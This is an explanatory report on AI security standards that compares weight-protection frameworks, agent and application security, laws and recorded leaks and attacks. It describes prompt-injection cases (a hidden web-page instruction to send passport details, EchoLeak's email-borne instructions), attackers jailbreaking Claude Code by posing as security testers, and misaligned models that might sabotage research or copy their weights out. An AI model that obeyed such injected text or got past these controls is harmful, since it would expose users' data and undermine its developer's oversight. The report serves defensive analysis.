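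One of the agenda's proposals for protecting weights is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside its casing. It would have no operating system or other general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit, and other machines could use it only through a very limited interface. But an attacker could still distil the model from its answers, so protecting the model would also depend on the people who monitor customer accounts.

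Separate standards for weights and applications could easily leave nobody responsible for this kind of copying. The evidence of distillation is in customer traffic, which a developer might leave to the team that looks for fraud and spam rather than the team that guards the weights. If each team assumes the other is watching for distillation, nobody may notice it.

A similar gap could exist for agents that work inside a developer. According to the agenda, traditional security frameworks tend to be designed for either many users with restricted access or a few trusted users with broad access. Internal agents can have broad access and act in large numbers. A weight standard written for human employees might not cover them, and an application standard written for customers' products might not either.

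A single framework would also help a developer set priorities. Suppose a company can afford either another layer of isolation for its weights or software that checks every action its customers' agents take. A weight standard would recommend the first and an agent standard the second, but neither would help the company compare them. If an attack later spread from an agent to the weights, the company might have complied with both standards and still have no one responsible for the connection between agents and weights.

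### What the experts ranked highest

*AI Security Priorities* draws on "more than 20" industry leaders, officials and other experts, who took part in different stages. Researchers from Irregular and RAND invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five. They used these conversations to help draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and scored each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

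The importance rankings therefore reflect the views of at most 14 people. Five of the ten highest-ranked projects deal directly with protecting weights or controlling agents. One of them, formal verification, would prove mathematically that an agent cannot take certain actions, such as sending more than a set amount of data out of a network.

| Project | Published rank | Rank before similar projects were merged | Average importance | Cost-effectiveness score |
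|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3 | 3 | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing for weights, code and data | 4 | 4 | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Secure weight module | 8 | 9 | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification of security properties | 9 | 10 | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10 | 11 | 33.14 | 0.84 |

A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second. The information-sharing entry combines two projects originally ranked second and seventh, so the last three projects in the table each moved up a place.

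The averages exceed 5 because the researchers converted the scores before averaging them. A 1 became −10, a 2 became 0, a 3 became 1, a 4 became 10 and a 5 became 100. The exact order within the top ten therefore means little. With 14 people scoring a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by about 6.4 points, and two such changes would have brought the risk management framework level with agent permissions, which ranked seven places higher.

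Cost-effectiveness is the average importance divided by the estimated effort, then divided by one more than the number of existing efforts. A project scores well if it is important, fairly easy and neglected. The risk management framework for agents ranked fourth on this measure, far ahead of the other four projects in the table. Security standards for AI ranked seventh, with a score of 0.54.

These results suggest that the experts would not want to give up either subject for the other. They are weaker evidence for combining the two, because participants scored separate projects and nobody asked them how many standards there should be.

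Some of the agenda's authors could also profit from its recommendations. Irregular sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of its co-founders, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-wrote the agenda and own shares in the company. Another author, Everett Smith, worked on the agenda while at RAND and is a co-founder of Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring agents. The agenda discloses these interests and acknowledges that more AI security standards could expand Irregular's market. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' businesses. Auditors would get work from either one broad framework or several narrow ones, so the conflict matters more to whether standards are needed than to how many there should be.

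The agenda's section on standards begins with three questions: which components need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is enough. Its main proposal is a matrix that lists components, such as hardware, networks, models and data, against security objectives, such as isolation, supervision and control of permissions. Standards developers would then work out which controls belong in each cell. For example, spare hardware might be practical only for critical infrastructure, while isolating pieces of software from each other might be necessary everywhere.

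The section also proposes more specialized projects. One would set standards for an agent's working memory, which includes its conversation history and the documents it retrieves, because an attacker can spread a prompt injection over several messages. Another would specify the technical controls that each of RAND's security levels requires. The agenda therefore keeps the levels as part of a larger plan. It supports covering the whole system but does not call for a single document to replace the levels.

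### Laws and codes that already combine the subjects

The closest example of a combined framework is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out how developers can manage the "systemic risks" of their models, a legal term for large-scale harm from the most capable ones. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

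A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write one framework for both. The developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safety or security measures, or both, and assesses the risks again. It must also define tiers of risk and describe the safety and security measures it would need at each tier. For example, a developer whose model could help someone design a pathogen would have to consider stricter filters and better protection of the weights in the same decision.

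The Dutch organization ALLAI (2025) gives filtering training data and releasing a model in stages as examples of safety measures. Security measures depend on a "Security Goal" that the developer specifies, and include protecting unreleased parameters and guarding against insiders. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the security duties cover physical infrastructure as well as models and apply throughout a model's lifecycle.

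The developer must finalize its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and it must review the framework at least once a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission will begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for models released before August 2025.

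Samwald and colleagues state that the code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Those providers should take into account the software that others may build around their models, but a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model has no duties under the chapter. A single hijacked assistant that forwards a customer's messages would not normally count as a systemic risk either. The code combines weight security with the prevention of large-scale harm and leaves most everyday application security to other rules.

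California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also combines the two subjects but relies mainly on disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks and takes account of national and international standards. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both theft and tampering, whether by employees or outsiders.

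Developers must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the framework must assess catastrophic risk from internal use, although developers can redact the framework to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. The public will see less about internal use than about released models. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

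SB 53 therefore covers misuse of internal models, one of the four risks outside RAND's levels, more directly than those levels do. But its item on weights doesn't specify an attacker that the developer should be able to stop. Two companies could describe their security practices honestly even if one could resist a criminal gang and the other could barely stop an amateur. To compare them, a reader would still need something like RAND's levels.

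The EU and California rules are similar enough for a developer to address them together. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that draws on both and adds example methods and best practices.

The American government uses the broadest definition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "across the AI technology stack", from design through deployment. The stack includes chips, data centres, data, models and applications. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

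The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop a joint strategy and guidance that set baseline AI security practices. These will apply to the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national security role, and officials must submit them for review before publication. Under a separate provision with the same deadline, officials must partner with willing private developers to help secure the most advanced AI, including against malicious distillation. The government may share intelligence, help vet employees and take part in mock attacks.

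The White House used a single definition of AI security but divided the work between rules for agencies and voluntary help for companies. The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency share the lead on both, so the same people can at least look for gaps between them.

| Text | Who has duties | Provisions on weights | Provisions on use | Main gap |
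|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Security measures that meet a stated goal | Safety measures matched to tiers of risk | Companies that only build applications |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Description of how they secure unreleased weights | Description of how they reduce catastrophic risks, including from internal use | No specified level of security |
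| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Voluntary partnerships with developers | Baseline practices for the agencies' own AI systems | Most commercial and private use |

Other general texts start from ordinary cybersecurity. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes a voluntary British code with baseline provisions for many types of AI system. The British government intended the code to be the basis for an international standard, TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in its Cyber AI Profile. A baseline has to suit both a small business that uses a chatbot and a company that trains frontier models, so it can't reasonably require everyone to withstand a foreign intelligence agency. A developer with valuable weights would still need more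 demanding rules.

### Whether a general framework would be too shallow

The main objection to a single framework is that general frameworks cover new kinds of system in too little detail. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tested this in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* for groups of agents that share memory, exchange messages and delegate tasks. They compared 16 security and governance frameworks against a list of 193 threats in nine categories.

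Many of the threats arise because people can't see what a group of agents is doing. In one example, a user approves a request to "schedule follow-up emails". The request doesn't show that the agents will use five tools, one of which searches a database of 50,000 customer records. In another, a task involving five agents produces five requests for approval. After enough of these, the user starts approving everything without reading it, and an attacker can slip in a dangerous action.

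Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on each threat using a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. The 16 frameworks averaged only 1.340 for data leakage and 1.231 for threats related to non-determinism, meaning that the same agents may act differently when given the same task again. Five threats received no coverage from any framework. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, a project of a nonprofit that works on software security, had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3 percent. A generative AI toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did best on system development and operation.

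The 65.3 percent figure seems to conflict with the paper's finding that no framework covers most of any category. Both could be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. In that case, a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33 percent, and 65.3 percent would correspond to an average of 1.96, just short of the expected 2.

The way Nguyen and colleagues drew up their list also made low scores more likely. They had a generative AI model suggest about 1,700 possible threats, and one certified professional did the first review. They prompted the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in several NIST publications. This was a sensible way to find new threats, but it removed many that the older frameworks were written to address. The low scores therefore show that general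 frameworks offer little on multi-agent systems, but they don't measure how well those frameworks deal with AI security as a whole.

Supporters of a single framework can point out that specialization hasn't solved the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues count the OWASP project and the Pentagon toolkit among the newer, more agent-oriented texts. These did better than the others, as the objection predicts, but they left gaps, and all sixteen documents together still missed five threats entirely.

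Part of the difficulty is that nobody yet knows what a detailed standard should require. *AI Security Priorities* says there is no consensus on what auditors should test, and that reliable tools don't exist for many attacks specific to AI. A standard for agents alone would face the same problem. The EU code deals with it by requiring developers to keep up with the state of the art, so their duties can change without a new edition. This approach works only once somebody has worked out what good practice is, which is hardest for the newest systems.

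A single framework could also contain detailed parts that experts revise at different times. The part on agents might need updating every few months, while the part on data centres could stay the same for years. This would answer much of the objection, but the result would closely resemble several standards published together. The remaining advantage would be that one body could settle disputes about responsibility where the parts overlap, such as whether the weight security team or the fraud team has to watch for distillation.

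## The case for separate standards that share controls

Standards bodies could also write separate standards but build them all from the same catalogue of security measures. One standard would cover model weights and another would cover agents, each with its own editors, tests and revision schedule. NIST is developing its AI security guidance this way, and the SL5 Task Force used NIST's catalogue for its draft standard.

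### Why the requirements differ

A weight standard must deal with far more capable attackers than most application standards do. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, require shielded racks around machines that run the most sensitive models, because a state could extract information from the electromagnetic signals the machines emit. The racks must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. A law firm that rents an AI assistant has no weights to shield, but it needs to limit which client files the assistant can open, and anyone who can email the firm might try to get around that limit.

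The two subjects also need different tests. An inspector can measure whether a capped network link ever exceeds its limit. A tester of prompt injection defenses can only report how many of the attacks they tried succeeded, and other attacks might work better. The Frontier Model Forum says that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, while conventional controls suit the environment in which an agent runs. It adds that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks. A single pass mark for both subjects would therefore combine a measured limit with a much less certain estimate.

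The requirements also change at different speeds. The rules for chips need to stay stable for years because new security features have long lead times, while agent technology changes much faster. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. By 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) had released separate guides to securing the protocol, language models and agents. All three apply the same list of measures, the CIS Controls, so companies that already use the list don't have to learn a new framework.

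A single framework could also contain parts that experts revise at different times, but separate standards let an assessor pass or fail a company on each subject separately. A developer could prove that its data centre meets SL5 while still working on the security of its agents, and the law firm could ignore the rules for data centres.

### Who has to do what

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that security guidance address each party according to the parts of an agent it controls. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel, and a web page contains hidden text telling the agent to send her passport details to a stranger. Several parties could help prevent this:

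- The model's developer can train the model to give the traveller's instructions priority over text from web pages.
- The company that offers the agent can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and keep a record of its actions.
- The suppliers of its tools and harness can build in permission checks and monitoring.
- The hotel's website may be able to detect what the agent has authority to do.
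- The traveller can decide whether the agent needs her passport at all, and withdraw its access after the booking.

Only the developer needs to guard the weights, so most companies that build on someone else's closed model would not need the weight standard. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic both develops models and offers agents, so it would have to meet more than one standard.

METR's comparison of twelve companies found that developers already make a similar distinction in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also separates the two when it assesses how developers plan to reduce risks. It lists information security controls against a model being stolen or copying itself out as "containment measures", and safeguards against misuse as "deployment measures". A third category, assurance processes, covers evidence that a model is safe when the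 other measures aren't enough.

The evaluation scored the frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median score on reducing risks was 21 percent. These scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

The evaluation also shows why separate measures still need a joint decision. It recommends that developers set risk thresholds and matching thresholds for how well their safeguards must work, and that they pause development or deployment if they can't meet the safeguard thresholds. Separate assessments might find excellent filters but poor protection for the weights, and someone would still have to decide whether to hold back the model.

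### How a control overlay works

A control is a security measure, such as reviewing logs. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which many organizations already use, is a catalogue of controls. Most of the controls suit any computer system, and many contain blanks for the organization to fill in.

A control overlay adapts part of the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the writers of an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance for a particular application, and fill in the values that the controls leave blank.

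For example, the catalogue has a control for two-person approval, but each organization decides which commands need it. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues tell organizations to focus on operations that involve "covered models" (those capable enough to need SL5) or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearances. The catalogue's wording stays the same, so an auditor who knows the catalogue only has to learn the additions.

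NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, describes how NIST plans to write its AI overlays. NIST first matches known attacks on AI with controls that could prevent them. It then identifies the controls it can assume an organization already has, and tailors controls to the use case. For example, the catalogue leaves the frequency of vulnerability scanning blank, and NIST proposes scanning when a system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at further intervals that depend on the risk.

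NIST assumes that organizations already follow its "moderate" baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. Its overlays therefore don't have to repeat the rules for passwords, backups and staff training. The overlays are voluntary, and organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025 with five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. In January 2026 it turned these into a plan for five reports, one of which would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

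| Planned report | Subject | What NIST had published by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | A summary in the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | An outline with 11 sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | A proposed use case |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | A proposed use case |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems | Two proposed use cases |

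The predictive AI outline covers two business tasks. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, then orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs. The outline lists almost 50 further controls that NIST might include, including logging and output filtering.

The project is behind schedule. NIST had hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, it planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. By December, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. The main change since January was the name, in which NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in October after a presidential order on terminology. NIST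 still plans to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

NIST also divides the subject differently from RAND, by type of AI system and by the roles of the people who work with them. Each of its five volumes covers several risks, and none deals only with weight theft. The developers' volume, for example, would map controls in the catalogue to two other NIST publications, one on secure software development for AI and the other on managing the misuse of powerful models, so it could cover both the protection of weights and misuse by customers.

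This suits organizations that use AI. A company that uses it to screen CVs, for example, can go straight to the predictive AI volume. It is less convenient for a developer that trains a model, adapts it and sells it as an agent, since three volumes could apply. NIST says organizations can combine its overlays for different types of AI.

### The SL5 draft

The task force's draft standard is further along than any of NIST's overlays, although it is only version 0.1. It adapts about 40 controls from ten parts of the catalogue and adds rules for buildings, based on American standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Because it focuses on measures that take a long time to put in place, it omits most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would also need. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, an existing set of high-security requirements.

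Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect more assets than RAND did in 2024. The assets they consider critical include research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs that could poison a model, and outputs that could help someone copy it. They focus mainly on developers close to automating their own AI research. At that stage, they expect more of a model's value to come from internal work than from customers.

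The design has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connections to outside networks but can link several sites through encrypted channels. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the systems that read the weights directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and run programs there interactively. Experiments that models write for themselves run on confined machines in the outer layer.

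The draft is weaker on models that act against their developer. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, as a kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. They expect defences against states to stop much of this, and they leave measures specific to misaligned models for later versions. A limit on outgoing data, for example, restricts a model that sends out its own weights just as it restricts a spy, but it would do little about a model that writes subtly faulty research code.

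An SL5 rating could also lack independence, because the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A separate standard lets specialists settle such questions without delaying the rules for email assistants.

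### Controls that serve both purposes

The table below compares how eight controls from the catalogue could protect weights and applications. Neither NIST nor the task force classifies controls this way, so the "Main use" column is an interpretation of their drafts and the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

| Control and catalogue number | Use for weights | Use for applications | Main use | Where the uses conflict |
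|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits, SC-7(10) | Cap the total data leaving an enclave | Block destinations and stop attackers from extracting private data | Both, with different settings | A tight cap leaves little room for answers and monitoring data |
| Least privilege, AC-6 | Give few people and programs access to the weights | Give an agent only the files and tools it needs | Both | Narrow permissions make an agent less useful |
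| Two-person approval, AC-3(2) | Require two people for operations on weights or keys | Reserve it for rare, high-stakes actions | Weights | Agents act too often for two people to check everything |
| Logging, AU-2 and AU-6 | Record who used the weights and what code ran | Record an agent's inputs, actions and approvals | Both | Detailed logs contain users' private data |
| Approved software only, CM-7(5) | Run only tested and signed code in an enclave | Restrict the tools an agent can start | Weights | Coding agents need to run code they have just written |
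| Screening of incoming data, AC-4(15) | Keep poisoned data and jailbreaks out of the secure network | Look for hidden instructions in emails and web pages | Both | Agents can't wait for a person to review every suspicious page |
| Network isolation, SC-7 | Cut the secure network off from outside | Keep an agent in a sandbox with few connections | Weights | Customers can't reach a model on an isolated network |
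| Real-time monitoring, SI-4(2) | Look for attempts to extract the model | Look for unusual actions by an agent | Both | Monitoring can intrude on users' privacy |

The same control can impose different requirements in different standards. SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration, appears in both the SL5 draft and NIST's predictive AI outline. The SL5 draft uses it to physically limit how fast data can leave an enclave, while NIST applies it to attackers who use an application to extract training data or details of the model. A company could meet the SL5 requirement and fail NIST's, because a customer might extract someone's medical history in a few sentences without coming near a bandwidth limit. An assessment therefore has to name the overlay as well as the control.

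Some measures that protect weights remove information that application security needs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers save bandwidth by deleting a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning and a 200-word answer, sending only the answer cuts the output by about 98 percent. But some developers scan an agent's reasoning for signs of prompt injection, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A scanner outside the enclave would no longer receive that reasoning. The developer could move the scanner inside, but would then have to test and sign every update before installing it, which could be too slow if attackers change their methods each week.

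Network isolation causes a more basic conflict. The public can't reach any part of the SL5 Network, so a developer can't serve customers from it directly. The developer could keep its most capable model inside and sell a less capable one from an ordinary data centre, but the second model's weights would have less protection than SL5 provides.

A developer can resolve other conflicts by changing where or when a control applies. The SL5 draft lets models run their own experiments only outside the enclaves. Two-person approval can work for copying weights to another site, which happens rarely, but probably not for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that approvals can create an illusion of oversight when people just click through them.

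Least privilege is harder to define for an agent because the permissions it needs change during a task. The Forum suggests granting each permission when the agent needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. This would be tiresome for someone whose agent updates a calendar from their inbox every day. In a separate concept paper, NIST asks whether permissions could adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

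Standards that share a control also share its weaknesses. The SL5 draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing some or all of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening is good enough against sophisticated attackers. If a developer used the same classifier to protect its secure network and its customers' agents, an attacker could practise on the public product and then use a successful prompt against the secure network. Two standards that call for the same control may therefore need different versions of it.

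### Gaps between the standards

Separate standards can still leave some risks uncovered, such as distillation through customer accounts. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect outputs that could help someone copy a model, but they designed their controls for a network without public customers. NIST's predictive AI outline addresses attackers who extract information about a model by using it, but it doesn't cover chatbots, and NIST hasn't drafted the generative AI volume. A chatbot developer who followed both existing drafts might still not monitor for distillation.

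Definitions in separate documents can also create gaps. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices apply when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. So if a hidden message makes an agent delete a database, the deletion alone does not count as one of these incidents.

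In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this definition a blind spot. He also objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act. His third objection is that the practices offer nothing to outside organizations harmed during a developer's tests. His company has a commercial interest in these problems, but the omissions matter to anyone who has to respond to an attack.

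Other NIST projects could cover at least the first two gaps. The October practices distinguish incidents in which an AI system is the source of harm from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. Hijacking an agent with a hidden message would probably count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering two additions to its general incident-response guide, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and one for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST's work on agent identity could cover accounts and tokens. But the additions are still under consideration and the identity project is still a concept paper, so they do not yet close the gaps.

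NIST's proposed format at least makes some gaps easier to find. Each control entry in an overlay has a space for assumptions. For instance, the entry on overload attacks lists the assumption that the organization's IT services already protect against them. A developer could check whether another standard covers each assumption and assign any uncovered ones to a named person. This works only for problems that the standards' writers have noticed.

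Assuming a moderate baseline could cause trouble for small companies. A five-person supplier of an AI add-on may store access keys for hundreds of customers without a full security programme. The agent overlay might tell those customers how to limit the add-on's access, but it would assume that the supplier already had basic protections for the keys. NIST has asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to the baseline.

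An organization could also use NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, as a common overview to check that its overlays together cover all the profile's goals. These are broad goals for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* reports that the profile rates each goal's priority from 1 to 3. However, the goals are too broad to determine who has to watch for distillation.

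Testing makes the remaining gaps easier to find. SC-7(10) already requires organizations to test whether data can get out, and both the SL5 draft and NIST's predictive AI outline include that control. A developer could therefore run one exercise for its weight and application teams, in which testers hijack an internal agent with a malicious file and then try to reach the weights. If they succeed, the developer will know which handover between the teams failed, even if each team had met its own standard.

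## Recorded weight leaks compared with recorded application attacks

Public accounts fit the claim that attacks on AI applications are more common than thefts of weights. Only a few leaks of weights have become public, and in the two best-known cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders. Attacks on applications appear more often, and one of them reached hundreds of organizations. But these accounts are a poor basis for estimating how often either happens, because people who steal weights usually have good reason to keep quiet, while those who find flaws in applications often want to publish them.

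### Leaks of model weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-3 on benchmarks. In early March, someone posted a download link for the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

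Approved recipients already had copies of the model, so leaking it didn't require breaking into Meta. One of them was the most likely source, although CyberScoop doesn't identify the person who posted the link. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its release strategy. CyberScoop reported no actual harm, but thought the model could easily produce spam and disinformation, while more specialized misuse would take some technical skill.

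RAND wrote in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked in "at least one known case (and arguably two)". It cited press reports about LLaMA and a Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. He described the file as a compressed copy of an older model.

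NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image-generation tools, is a better example of a break-in. In October 2022, the company said an intruder had got into its code repositories. Files that reportedly included its image models were soon circulating online. Those models were adapted versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the theft gave the public far less than a theft from a frontier developer would.

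The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The NovelAI case appears to conflict with this finding, but NovelAI confirmed the loss of software and source code, so a strict reader could still call the theft of its weights unconfirmed. The LLaMA and Mistral cases fit the finding if "theft" excludes leaks by people who received the weights legitimately.

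Leaks and break-ins require different defences. Better security on Meta's servers could not have kept LLaMA secret once hundreds of computers elsewhere might hold a copy. Under RAND's benchmarks, developers should keep sensitive data inside the organization from SL1, and at SL3 authorized users can work with the weights only through an interface that hinders copying. Either rule would have prevented the LLaMA leak, but researchers could not then have run and modified the model on their own machines, which was much of the purpose of the release.

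### Break-ins that stopped short of the weights

Several intrusions at leading developers became public in 2026, but the companies did not report any stolen weights in their accounts. In October, the startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in third-party software. The agents succeeded in less than 12 hours, after Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

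Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which included contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not accessed source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Cathedral's draft report described obtaining more data, including salaries and internal messages about advanced models, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*. Anthropic did not confirm that Cathedral had obtained this additional data.

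This was a test that Cathedral submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, although Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral sells offensive and defensive cyber services to the American government, so it benefits from a dramatic result. The test is also weak evidence that the weights were safe, because the tester stopped after reaching the personnel files, and a spy with another six months might have gone further.

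Big Bang News reports a similar case at OpenAI. In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron AI got into internal systems through flaws in OpenAI's developer community site and received a bounty.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that developers use internally, lists some earlier lapses:

- In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.
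- In March 2026, Anthropic misconfigured its content management system and exposed information about Mythos, a model it had not yet announced.
- Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code application.

According to the essay, frontier companies' security is roughly equivalent to SL3. If so, a company can meet SL3 and still have repeated embarrassing exposures, because SL3 is mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights.

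### Attacks on applications

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential text through the web address of an image, much as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app.

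EchoLeak used Copilot's legitimate permission to read the victim's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The attack therefore shows that a widely used product was vulnerable, but it is not a case of actual theft.

Two months later, attackers did steal data through Drift, an AI chat service for company websites that belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from Salesforce accounts. Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. The attackers also searched the data for passwords and keys to other services.

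The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce treated the attackers' requests as coming from an application its customers had approved. The attackers did not need to trick a model with a prompt. A conventional business tool with the same access could have led to the same loss, so some analysts might leave Drift out of a count of attacks on AI.

The other two cases involve unauthorized or harmful use of a model itself.

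#### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. In November, it reported that the group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* summarizes the report.

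The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They then ran several instances of Claude Code together. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, faster than any human team could. People still had to check its results, because it sometimes invented findings or presented public information as a discovery.

The attack didn't succeed against every target, but Blaze Media doesn't say how many organizations lost data or how much the attack cost them in total. The 80 to 90 percent figure describes how the hackers divided the work and doesn't measure the damage. It comes only from Anthropic, which had the logs but also had an interest in showing that it could catch such users.

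Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a stolen copy of Claude, the 30 victims could have recorded the same espionage as ordinary hacks, with nothing to connect it to a stolen model.

#### Unauthorized use of Mythos

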